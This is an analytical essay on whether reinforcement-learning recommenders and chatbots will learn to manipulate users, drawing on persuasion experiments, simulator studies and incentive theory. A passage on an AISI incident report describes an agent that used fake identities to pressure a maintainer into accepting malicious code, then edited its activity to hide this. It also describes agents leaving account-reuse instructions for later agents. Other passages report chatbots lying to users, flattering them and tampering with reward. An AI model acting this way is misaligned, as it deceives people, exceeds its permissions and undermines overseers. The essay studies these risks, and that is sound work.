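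Carroll, Dragan and colleagues cite studies in which changes to online content affected people's moods, beliefs and preferences. This supports the first of nora's two conditions, that people are malleable. The second, that algorithms are strong enough to detect this malleability, needs a different kind of evidence.

Audits of recorded behavior can follow people as they move from mild channels to extreme ones. But those people may have made the move anyway, or on a friend's advice. An experiment like the one Groff sketched deals with this problem by randomly assigning people to use a feed or not. If views harden only among those who use the feed, the feed caused the difference.

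That still wouldn't show that the algorithm had learned to harden anyone's views. Reallyeli's explanation would fit the result just as well, since extreme posts get immediate clicks and change people as a by-product. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a recommender with no ability to plan drove users into addiction-like behavior. It learned only from whether users accepted each recommendation. The researchers had set most content to be addictive for one group of users, and most of that group developed this behavior.

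Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a precise test of whether a recommender has learned to exploit its influence on people's preferences. The test compares it with the same recommender trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on what people later prefer. The original is exploiting its influence if and only if the two would make different choices in some situation, so a recommender can change people a great deal without meeting this definition.

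This test would be easy to run in a simulation by setting the polarization factor to 1, training again and checking whether the recommender still showed right-wing articles to left-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead infer the answer from the pattern of recommendations. Their inference is reasonable, because right-wing articles get 0.1 clicks each from left-wing users when other articles would get 0.4, and the recommender would need to show only a few of them to test a user's reactions.

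A company can't switch off the effect of posts on its users, but it could train two versions of a feed that differ only in the discount factor γ, assign users to them at random, and survey their attitudes as well as count their clicks. YouTube and the short-video engineers have already run live tests of different horizons. If attitudes changed more under the longer horizon, that would be evidence that planning made a difference.

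Even this would leave some doubt. Suppose the longer-horizon feed learns that people return sooner if it shows them more from creators they follow, and some of those creators are political. Users' views could harden even though the hardening itself did not increase the feed's reward. The harm to users might be the same, but the feed would have learned about their loyalty to creators, which it would also have learned if nobody's views could change.

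### What a null result would leave open

If the surveys found no difference, that would be evidence against large and widespread effects of the version tested. It would be much weaker evidence about rare or slow effects, or about what a better-trained version could learn.

If a feed shifts the attitudes of 2% of its users by half a standard deviation and has no effect on the rest, the average shift is 0.01 standard deviations. A study would need 160,000 people per group to detect an effect that small. Researchers would do better to identify in advance who might be susceptible and study those people separately.

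In the Kuaishou test, the gains in daily users and retention grew slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply until day 100, so a test that ended after two months would have missed most of the improvement. Effects on attitudes could take as long to appear, or longer.

Earlier recommendations may also have changed the people in the comparison group. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues warn that past recommendations may already have pushed existing users' preferences to extremes, so that predictions of how a new system will change them miss some of its effects. An experiment on the same users can miss effects for a similar reason. If years of earlier feeds have made users' interests hard to change, a new feed may have little further effect, and the two groups will look alike. New users would make a better test, but a company has fewer of them and knows less about them.

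Finally, a null result applies only to the policy tested. As in Bob's case, researchers can't tell from it whether influence would not have raised the reward or training missed a strategy that would have. If training missed one, the same experiment on next year's version could come out differently.

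## Whether larger scale wears the protection away

Premise 3 is that the difficulty of reinforcement learning will last. Some obstacles may last and others may not, because more computing power lets a developer run more training attempts but can't make a month of someone's life pass faster. Which ones last also depends on what developers enlarge or improve, since a larger model helps with different obstacles than a larger set of records or a better training method.

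### Starting from what people already do

The one-in-a-million chance of a six-step strategy was calculated for a system that picks the right action one time in ten at each step. A language model starts with better odds because, before any RL, developers train it to predict huge amounts of human writing (pretraining). This writing includes sales manuals, campaign speeches and court reports about confidence tricksters, so the model is already likely to produce the moves people use to win someone over. If this raises the chance of each right step from 0.1 to 0.7, the chance of all six rises to 0.7⁶, or about one in nine. The strategy would then appear nearly 1,200 times in 10,000 conversations. At the original odds, it had only a 1% chance of appearing at all.

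With the same change, the chance of thirty right steps in a row rises from one in 10³⁰ to about one in 44,000. Given ten million chances on a platform, the model would complete the whole sequence more than 200 times, but in the laboratory it probably still wouldn't complete it once.

These figures overstate the system's chances of success, because they are calculated as if the steps were independent. Motwani and colleagues trained a small model on chains of school mathematics problems. Before this training, the model solved 82.79% of single problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved about 39% of chains of five, but it solved only 3.57%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long tasks require further skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. A long campaign of manipulation would need similar skills, since the system has to stay consistent with what it told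 the person last week.

To persuade someone in a single conversation, though, current models need no search. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain discuss a policy question by text with either an AI or a human persuader. They instructed the models to argue with facts and evidence but gave them no further training. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something neutral, the debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

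Much of this advantage seems to come from speed. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people changed their views than the number of accurate claims, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

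Persuading someone with true and relevant facts isn't manipulation as defined here, so the experiment doesn't measure manipulation. It does suggest that pretraining and ordinary development already give models the ability to change people's minds in 15 minutes. RL that rewards people's approval starts with that ability in place. Safety training makes harmful replies less likely, but in experiments by Williams and colleagues its effect lasted only a few rounds.

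### Lengthening the task in stages

Motwani and colleagues also offer the clearest result on credit assignment. In their simplified model, a curriculum keeps the number of attempts needed in each training batch from growing exponentially. Training starts with the first step alone, then covers the first two, and so on, with a reward at the end of each shortened task.

Training moves on from step k once the chance of getting it right, given that the earlier steps went right, is at least 1 − ε. The value of ε has to be small enough that

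(1 − ε)^H ≥ c

where c is the success rate the developer wants on the full task. Since the system has mastered the earlier steps by the time it meets a new one, it gets through them at least a fraction c of the time, so successes stay common. The batch then needs to grow only in proportion to 1/ε, which is roughly proportional to H.

With H = 30 and c = 0.5, ε is about 0.023 and 1/ε is about 44. If the chance of success on the full task halves with every added step, direct training needs a batch proportional to 2³⁰, about a billion. Constant factors and the thirty separate stages change these numbers, but not nearly enough to close the gap. The proof assumes that each stage leaves earlier skills intact and that the gains from further practice don't shrink too quickly as the model nears mastery of a step.

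The experiments support the idea on a small scale. The curriculum had five stages, each with 200 problems and 200 training steps, and nearly tripled the model's success on chains of five. When the researchers used the same computing power to train on all five lengths mixed together, the model solved no chains of five. The curriculum also helped with chains longer than any in training. On chains of six, for example, success rose from zero to 3.53%.

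Motwani and colleagues tested some researchers' belief that RL only makes a language model more likely to do what it could already do. They gave the models up to 128 attempts at each problem. With many attempts, the model trained with ordinary RL did about as well as the untrained one, while the curriculum model stayed well ahead, which suggests that it had learned something new. Still, the curriculum model failed on more than 90% of chains of five, and results from a model with three billion parameters may not hold for much larger ones.

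Shen and colleagues found that a curriculum also helps web agents. Training with a fixed limit of 30 steps made their agent worse, but raising the limit gradually during training made it 9% better than the untrained agent on WebVoyager.

Staged training helps a system learn manipulation only if shorter versions of it also earn reward. The first two problems in a chain of five are useful practice for all five. But the invented political campaign loses clicks at every horizon up to 50 evenings. A feed trained this way would spend the early stages learning to avoid strident posts, and would reach the longer horizons less likely to try the campaign than when it started. Flattery that turns into dependence earns reward from the first reply and may keep earning it over a week or a year, so each stage would prepare the system for the next. A developer who lengthens a chatbot's training conversations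 in stages to keep training stable could unintentionally provide that preparation.

### Which training makes a model more persuasive

Another way around credit assignment is to predict the final result from an unfinished conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a study with 76,977 participants in Britain. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. YouTube's 2016 recommender used the same kind of rule.

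Using a reward model to choose replies made open-source models more persuasive by 2.32 percentage points. The persuasive effect of one model with only eight billion parameters rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added just 0.26 points, which could be chance. So predicting which reply would work helped more than imitating successful conversations. The reward model gave commercial models a much smaller gain of about 0.63 points, perhaps because their replies varied less and gave it less choice.

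Across all the models, a tenfold increase in pretraining computing power was associated with a 1.59-point increase in persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but given different later training, differed by 3.50 points, which is more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. Anyone watching for a shrinking safety margin would therefore learn more from changes in training methods than from model size.

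Selecting for persuasion also lowered the open-source models' share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. This drop may be a by-product rather than a cause of the added persuasiveness, since telling one model to make up information made its claims less accurate but didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

The reward model depended on surveys of people's opinions before and after the conversation, which aren't available for ordinary chatbot conversations. A company could instead train a reward model to predict thumbs-up ratings or return visits. The conversations in the study lasted nine minutes on average, but for a campaign over months, the company would first have to collect results that took months to appear.

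### Better predictions against noise

The amount of noise a company faces depends partly on its data. In the rule n = 16σ²/δ², the variance σ² need only include variation that the company can't predict. If a model can predict three quarters of the variation in people's clicks from their past behavior, detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations takes 40,000 people per group instead of 160,000. Kuaishou's retention system also used predictions to reduce noise.

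Larger models should improve such predictions, but events outside the app limit how accurate they can be. Noise will therefore probably still hide very small influences, which have the least effect on any one person.

### Simulated people in place of real ones

Developers who use simulated users don't have to wait for real people, but the simulators' usefulness depends on how well they predict what real people do. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small chatbot with RL against different simulated users. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user. Another was the same model, trained further on messages that real users had written to chatbots.

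Next, 283 people compared the chatbots on writing tasks. The chatbot trained against the role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with its untrained version, so the training had no detectable benefit. The chatbot trained against the simulator fitted to human messages won 58.1%.

In the first training run, the chatbot's score with the role-player it trained with rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. With the simulator fitted to human messages, its score rose less, from 60.9 to 72.9, so some of what it had learned worked only on the role-player.

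Using a larger language model to play the user brought no significant improvement, but size did help when the simulators were fitted to human messages. Enlarging these simulators from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the trained chatbot's win rate over the untrained one from 67.9% to 75.0% on a benchmark built from real requests. This suggests that more computing power makes a simulator more useful when it has enough human data to learn from. Companies with millions of recorded conversations have that data, unlike most outside researchers.

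The gap between simulated and real users is still wide. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 real participants on an index of how closely they resemble real users. The best simulator scored 76.0, and humans scored 92.7. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap for 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. These simulators missed some real user behaviors and produced others that real users don't show.

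Suh and colleagues studied helpfulness, using training conversations of up to five exchanges. To simulate someone over 100 evenings, a company would need records that follow people for that long. Large platforms have such records. A simulated evening takes almost no time, so once the records were collected, the company could try thousands of campaigns without waiting 100 evenings for each.

But if no feed has run a campaign like the new one, the simulator has to extrapolate, and training will favor campaigns whose effects it overestimates. To find out whether a campaign works, the company has to try it on people and wait another 100 evenings. Suh and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, which is that a simulator has to remain realistic as the chatbot's behavior changes, and they suggest retraining the simulator repeatedly. Simulation therefore reduces the number of long waits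 but doesn't eliminate them.

These errors make it harder for a company to profit from manipulation, but they don't necessarily protect users. If a simulator wrongly predicts that strident posts will bring in more clicks later, the feed may show those posts and harden people's views without earning the company anything.

### Manipulation as part of another plan

So far the system has had to learn manipulation from the rewards that manipulation brings. A capable agent may not need those rewards. If it can plan in general and knows how people influence each other, it can work out in the middle of a task that someone stands in the way and choose a familiar way to influence that person.

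In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a case of this in its *Incident Report*. According to the report, agents were working on a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access when one of them, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

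Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI regards the deception as a by-product of working on the task. The agent could have done this even if its training never included a stubborn maintainer or any reward for fooling one. If an agent can put the six right steps together when it needs them, it matters little how likely it was to stumble on them during training. The safety margin therefore gives no protection against this kind of manipulation.

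The incident doesn't show that any system has learned to shift people's preferences. The agent's plan required a single approval from one person, regardless of what he valued, and the attempt failed. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. The agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly, but AISI can't yet tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

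AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and 43 of the runs. These figures can't show how often such actions occur in ordinary use. In one case, an agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used those accounts. This matters for long campaigns because a plan can continue beyond the run in which it began, even if no single agent works for long.

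### How long a plan an agent can carry through

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known estimates of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed half the time. This differs from the optimization horizon, which is a property of training. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports METR's estimates as about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The second estimate has a wide uncertainty range, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

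By this measure, a campaign that takes ten minutes of work an evening for thirty evenings is a five-hour task, well within the 12-hour estimate. But METR's estimates count hours of work at a computer, and a campaign also has to keep influencing someone through thirty days of their life. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score all of METR's tasks automatically, and none involves interaction with other autonomous agents. The estimates are evidence that agents can keep a long piece of work on course, but much weaker evidence that they can keep influencing a person.

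The growth in these horizons is also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Extending the trend to tasks that take months assumes that further tenfold increases will be similarly difficult.

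*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new measurements that METR published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, the results show that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The summary adds that RL is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

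A defender of premise 3 can reasonably build on that, since confirming whether someone's values have changed over a year is slow. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents can handle only far shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. The same point does not suggest that people are protected from quick manipulation, where a rating arrives within seconds and a computer can count it.

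### What depends on people

Exploration and credit assignment are engineering problems that developers want to solve for coding, research and customer service. Any general solution will also be available to systems that deal with people. The protection that comes from people themselves seems more likely to last, since they change slowly, forget, grow suspicious and leave.

The delay is the firmest of these limits. Each stage of the curriculum in the mathematics experiments took 200 training steps. If each step had to wait for the results of a 100-evening campaign, one stage would take about 55 years. But if a few rounds were enough, as they were for the harmful behavior that Williams and colleagues saw, a company would need only about a year. The delay may therefore rule out methods that need many small corrections, but not methods that learn a lot from each round.

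The persuasion experiments provide little evidence about such lasting change. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, a follow-up to the comparison with elite debaters surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but it was still larger than that of the human persuaders, which was no longer detectable. The AI had also beaten professional fundraisers at eliciting donations to charity, but neither had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

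Repetition could change this, and Hackenburg and colleagues list it as a question for future work. Suppose that every conversation adds the same amount and that 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month. Monthly conversations could then move a person at most about 1.7 times as far as a single conversation does, and weekly ones about five times as far. The assumption of equal effects is crude, because opinions can't move indefinitely and people may tire of hearing the same case. But a chatbot that someone talks to every day has many more chances to persuade them than one that has a single paid conversation with a stranger.

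People may also learn to discount what an AI tells them, but the evidence for this is weak so far, since labeling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive. Attention may be a stronger limit. The participants were paid to take part, and few people would choose to spend 14 minutes debating policy with a machine. Attention limits companion chatbots less, because their users come for the conversation. A person who gets bored or annoyed and leaves a feed brings in no more clicks, so a campaign that drives many people away may not be worth running, even if training can easily find it.

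That last limit grows stronger when training accounts for more of the future. As with clickbait, a longer horizon and better credit assignment would let training count the users a chatbot loses by falsely confirming their bookings. These changes would not prevent flattery that a user enjoys for years and never has reason to regret.

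## Whether an incentive is a forecast

People who doubt that the difficulty of RL will last often reason from incentives. If every policy that scores highest on an objective influences people, they expect training on that objective to produce such a policy sooner or later. The argument has three steps:

1. Training moves policies toward higher reward.
2. Better training moves them further.
3. What is optimal therefore indicates where behavior is heading, though not when it will arrive.

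Williams and colleagues reason this way about chatbots trained on user feedback. They attribute manipulation to flaws in the feedback rather than in their training method, which they treat as a stand-in for stronger future methods. With more powerful optimizers, they write, "we would only expect manipulative behaviors to be more effective, not be reduced". In their comparison of two methods, the one that only imitated well-rated conversations learned manipulation more slowly and less reliably. This result fits their expectation, but both methods are simple, so it is weak evidence about much stronger ones.

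Step 1 is close to true by design. In the chatbot experiments, ratings rose and then leveled off. Williams and colleagues evaluated the version with the highest reward because a developer would choose it. But ratings can level off long before a chatbot reaches the best possible policy.

Step 2 has exceptions. Better credit assignment can reduce clickbait, because training then counts the readers whom misleading headlines drive away. In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, population-based training was associated with less change in users when recommenders were under 60% accurate. So behavior can move away from the optimum before moving toward it, and the optimum depends on the time horizon.

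Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behavior would improve performance, revealed to a learner if the learner would come to act on it with enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. A revealed incentive may still not be pursued because the learner is too small, has too little data or is unlucky. Forecasting behavior from an incentive that is merely present, as in step 3, therefore requires assuming that the incentive will be revealed to the learner and that the learner will pursue it.

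### Getting stuck for good

One objection is that training can settle permanently in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would score higher. Krueger and colleagues built a prediction task with such a local optimum. At every step, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the sum of its squared errors. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step and therefore easy to predict.

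Suppose that both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an average loss of 2. If it instead predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number, its loss on that number rises to about 1.25 and its loss on the first falls to zero, so its total loss falls to about 1.25. But if it moves gradually from 0 to 0.4, its total loss rises to 2.16 because its loss on the first number has not yet fallen. It therefore moves back to 0, and more training of the same kind would not help.

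Ordinary learners almost always stayed below 0.5 in this experiment, partly because their training counted only the current loss. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, learners in large populations often rose above 0.5, because a large population is more likely to include a few with unusually good long-term results.

The best reply to the objection is that a policy stuck under one training method may not be stuck under another. Developers change methods for reasons unrelated to manipulation, and a new method may produce manipulative behavior that the old one could not. This reply preserves the forecast as a claim about the methods that developers will adopt over the years, but the forecast no longer implies that a particular system will start to manipulate people if its developer simply trains it for longer.

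### Incentives too small to matter

Another objection is that many policies earn nearly the same reward. Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive doesn't measure the incentive's size. Over a horizon of 51 evenings, the invented thirty-evening campaign earns 309 clicks, while leaving the person alone earns 306. Over 100 evenings, the figures are 750 and 600. The definition treats the two cases alike, but at 51 evenings a feed that never runs the campaign loses only 1% of its clicks, which its developer would hardly notice.

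A longer horizon doesn't necessarily solve this. The proof of Theorem 1 shows that, once the horizon H is long enough, influence yields over ε × H more reward than the alternative, where ε is a minimum advantage per step. If ε is a thousandth of a click, influence is only guaranteed to yield more than 10 extra clicks over 10,000 evenings, while leaving the person alone at 6 clicks an evening would yield 60,000.

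A defender of the forecast can reply that a small average can hide large differences between users, as when a chatbot learns to target the 2% of users who are gameable. If many policies earn almost the same reward, that alone doesn't protect people either, because chance may decide which policy training settles on, and some of them may influence people.

A more informative figure would be how much reward the best policy that leaves people alone gives up, which is 3 clicks at 51 evenings and 150 at 100. A developer could compare this with the noise in training and with the rewards of other strategies the system might learn first.

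### Changes of objective, missing dates and side effects

Developers also change the objective when they see harm. OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait. A forecast based on the old objective can be wrong because developers no longer use it.

But developers react only to harm they notice, and changing the objective can create new incentives. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to recognize as harmful. Carroll and colleagues add that the economic pressures on companies developing AI often conflict with users' well-being. Forecasts based on incentives should therefore be more accurate for influence that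 is profitable and hard to notice than for influence that would quickly cause a scandal.

A more basic problem is that an incentive doesn't come with a date or a probability. Krueger and colleagues ran a simple learner five times on their version of the prisoner's dilemma, where the designer wants it to defect. In three runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time, and in the other two it learned to defect. The rewards and the algorithm were the same in every run, so analyzing the incentive alone could not have predicted which runs would keep cooperating.

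An incentive doesn't supply a probability, but researchers can use it to decide which behavior to count. They can then estimate the behavior's probability from repeated runs and the date it will appear from the trend across methods. In a larger set of 30 runs, the same kind of learner ended up cooperating in 10. This approach works well for small simulations, but a developer can rarely afford 30 training runs for a feed or a large chatbot. Without them, a prediction that the behavior will "eventually" appear could mean next year or long after the product has disappeared.

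The last objection is that Carroll and colleagues count side effects as influence incentives. Their example is an objective that rewards only random actions. They contrast their definition with a narrower one by Everitt and colleagues (2021), which requires that the system could achieve a different score if it could also set the person's cognitive states directly. A system rewarded for random actions could not, because its score doesn't depend on those states, but a system rewarded for clicks usually could.

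Carroll and colleagues defend the broader definition by pointing out that the earlier work that treated side effects as fairly innocuous included a simulated recommender in which this assumption failed. Their argument seems right for predicting whether people will change at all, but it is less convincing for predicting manipulation. Better training pushes a click-maximizing feed toward whatever changes in people bring more clicks. It doesn't push side effects in any particular direction, so there is no reason to expect them to become more manipulative as training improves.

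The absence of an incentive is also a poor forecast of safety. Krueger and colleagues note that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences may have no incentive to preserve them either, and may still change them incidentally.

### Present, conditional and precautionary readings

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three different claims as one. Someone who says that a click-maximizing feed has an incentive to polarize its users may mean any of the following:

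- **Present:** feeds trained this way polarize their users now.
- **Conditional:** they will do so if optimization becomes strong enough.
- **Precautionary:** the risk is serious enough to justify checking.

The present reading is the easiest to refute. It is false of a particular system if a sufficiently sensitive test finds that the system doesn't influence people in the predicted way, whatever the reason. For example, anyone who predicted from the incentive alone that ordinary learners would cross 0.5 in the prediction task would have been wrong. Researchers rarely have a sensitive enough test for real feeds, so the claim is hard to refute there.

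The conditional reading is closest to how Carroll and colleagues explain their definition. They say that even in the example of the random actions, influence follows "insofar as the optimization is successful". If "strong enough" means strong enough to find an optimal policy, the claim follows from the definition, so no experiment on a trained system can refute it. A critic can only dispute the model, for instance by showing that people don't change as it assumes or that some optimal policy doesn't influence them.

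If "strong enough" is left vague, any negative result can be explained by saying the optimizer was too weak. When longer horizons brought no significant increase in harmful behavior, Williams and colleagues blamed their multi-step training method. The instability of their training was independent evidence for this explanation. But nobody had said in advance how good an optimizer would have to be, so the result could not count against the prediction.

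A matched control could make the conditional reading refutable. Researchers could design simulated users who can be won over in two ways, one manipulative and one harmless, with the same number of steps, delay and reward. The harmless way might be ten turns of patient teaching that users rate highly only at the end. If training produced the teaching but repeatedly failed to produce the manipulation, the optimizer would have been strong enough, and the prediction would be false for that setting. If training produced neither, the experiment would not test the prediction.

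The two strategies would also have to be about equally likely at the start of training. That would be hard to achieve with a model whose safety training favors teaching, so researchers might have to use one without safety training.

Krueger and colleagues came close to this kind of test. They made their tasks simple enough to be confident that a learner would pursue any incentive revealed to it. To check whether a longer outer horizon alone could reveal an incentive, they replaced population-based training with an ordinary RL method that adjusted the learners to maximize their total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. Their prediction set a threshold for when cooperation would appear, so cooperation at T = 1 would have counted against it.

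The precautionary reading makes the weakest claim about behavior, but it can still be wrong. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that an incentive has led to manipulation that would cost users $10 million, and that a check would catch and prevent it half the time. The check is then worth up to $250,000. If the chance is only 0.1%, the check is worth up to $5,000. So the warning doesn't have to include a date, but it does have to include a rough probability.

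The precautionary reading would lose support if systems with influence incentives turned out to manipulate people no more often than systems without them, since the analysis would then be no help in deciding what to check. The broad definition makes this a real risk, because almost any system that talks to people changes them somehow. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless seem to intend the analysis to guide such checks, as they hope their work will support empirical monitoring.

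### How earlier predictions turned out

The record of predictions from incentives is short, and most of it comes from researchers who were looking for such incentives.

Sycophancy is the best-known successful prediction from an incentive. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues warned that whenever training uses human feedback, a system could improve its results by altering people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) then found that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs. According to Williams and colleagues, these studies gave some evidence that training on human feedback contributes to this behavior, but left it unclear how much of it was already in the pretraining data. The experiments with simulated users in 2024 and the GPT-4o update in 2025 strengthened the evidence that such training contributes.

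The evidence supports the general prediction that systems trained on approval will seek it by means other than good work. It does not yet support the more specific warning from 2020, because a chatbot can flatter people without changing what they want.

Researchers also predicted that AI systems would interfere with whatever grades them. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter discussed tampering with reward signals that come from people. In 2024, Denison and colleagues examined whether language models would progress from sycophancy to tampering with their own reward. According to Williams and colleagues, the models did so only in very rare cases, even with a carefully designed sequence of training tasks. The prediction named no frequency, so a few cases are enough to support it, but they are little evidence of how common the behavior would have been in ordinary training at that time.

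Russell claimed in 2019 that feeds make people more predictable. The claim remains untested in real feeds, and the effect has appeared only in simulations with the mechanism built in.

Some predictions were less accurate. Williams and colleagues cite earlier suggestions that manipulation would be most prominent with long horizons, but they looked for this in chatbots and did not find it. The theory also led people to expect that learners which value only the current reward would ignore future gains, but the learners did not ignore them in three of the five runs described above. That failure matters as much as the others because the prediction was reassuring.

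A reassuring forecast has also succeeded. Clickbait should lose its advantage when a system optimizes over a longer horizon, and Carroll and colleagues, citing a 2019 talk by Minmin Chen, report that YouTube tested this successfully.

| Prediction | Stated by | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems trained on human feedback seek approval by means other than good work | 2020 | 2022–2025 | borne out |
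| Systems trained on human feedback change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy | 2020 | in simulated feeds only | untested with real people |
| Systems tamper with their own reward | 2018 | 2024 | borne out in very rare cases |
| Feeds make users more predictable | 2019 | in simulation only | untested in real feeds |
| Longer horizons increase manipulation | 2020 | 2022, 2024 | borne out in a simulated feed, not borne out in chatbots |
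| Longer horizons reduce clickbait | 2019 | 2019 | borne out, by YouTube's account |
| Learners that value only the current reward ignore future gains | 2020 | 2020 | borne out for most simple learners, not for one type |
| Rotating learners among environments stops them from exploiting future gains | 2020 | 2020 | mostly borne out in simple tests, not borne out in a simulated news feed |

The clearest successful predictions, about flattery and clickbait, concern influence that is rewarded almost immediately. Predictions about slow influence are mostly untested or have mixed results. This pattern may be a coincidence because there are so few entries, but we would expect it if premise 1 is right about current training methods.

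A list like this also makes the theory look more accurate than it is, because people remember and cite successes more than failures. Suppose theorists made 20 predictions and 5 came true. If later papers mention 80% of the successes but only 20% of the failures, a reader will find 4 successes and 3 failures and conclude that the theory is right more than half the time, when its real success rate is 25%.

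The choice of experiments adds to the bias. Williams and colleagues say they picked their four kinds of conversation because they expected harmful effects there. This is a sensible way to show that a problem can occur, but the results can't be used to estimate how often predictions of this kind come true.

Explanations made after the fact should not count as predictions either. Carroll and colleagues write that sycophancy and clickbait are consistent with their theory, but both were already well known in 2024. The theory is also flexible enough to explain flattery in two ways. In one place they compare training chatbots on human ratings to optimizing an objective scored by the person's final state, and in another to optimizing a myopic one. The existence of flattery therefore doesn't show which comparison is right.

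### Security through obscurity

Security through obscurity means protecting a system by hiding its weaknesses instead of fixing them. Carroll and colleagues compare this with building AI systems on the assumption that people's preferences never change. They believe most systems trained and deployed with people will affect those people's preferences, whether or not anyone intends it, so leaving the effect out of the model does not solve the problem.

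They make a similar comparison with "fairness through unawareness", which means withholding a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity from a model in the hope that it will treat groups alike. Other information can stand in for the attribute, as favorite color did for gullibility in one experiment by Williams and colleagues.

Ignoring influence is only loosely comparable to security through obscurity, and in one respect it is worse. A company that keeps a software flaw secret knows about the flaw and hides it from attackers. Designers who ignore influence don't know what to look for, and they hide nothing from the training process, which still receives rewards from people who can be influenced.

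Relying on the difficulty of RL is a closer match. People still have weaknesses, but they are protected because training hasn't found a way to exploit them. That protection can end without warning. Krueger and colleagues caution that seemingly innocuous changes to a learning algorithm may reveal incentives that designers didn't know about.

An attacker can keep pursuing a goal through repeated failures, but reinforcement learning steers a system toward behavior that has already earned reward. Someone who suspects a flaw in a bank's software may spend months on failed attempts because she knows what success would bring. A learner that loses 100 points the first time it exposes Bob to conspiracy theories becomes less likely to try again, whereas a person who set out to radicalize Bob would accept that loss for the sake of what came next. Attackers can also read about each other's discoveries.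 A weakness that determined attackers would find in a week might therefore remain undiscovered through years of training, which makes obscurity a better defense here than it usually is in computer security.

This advantage is smallest for flattery and other manipulation that earns a little more reward at each step. Training can produce such behavior without any intent to manipulate.

This protection also disappears if someone uses training as a tool. Carroll and colleagues note that targeted influence is already fairly straightforward, since a developer can reward a system for the outcomes he wants. A developer who wanted to harden people's political views could survey them each week and reward every shift in the right direction. Training would then not involve the early losses that steer the click-maximizing feed away from manipulation. An agent that makes plans, like the one that pressed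 a software maintainer to approve malicious code, can also look for a person's weak point, as an attacker would, before it has ever been rewarded for exploiting one.

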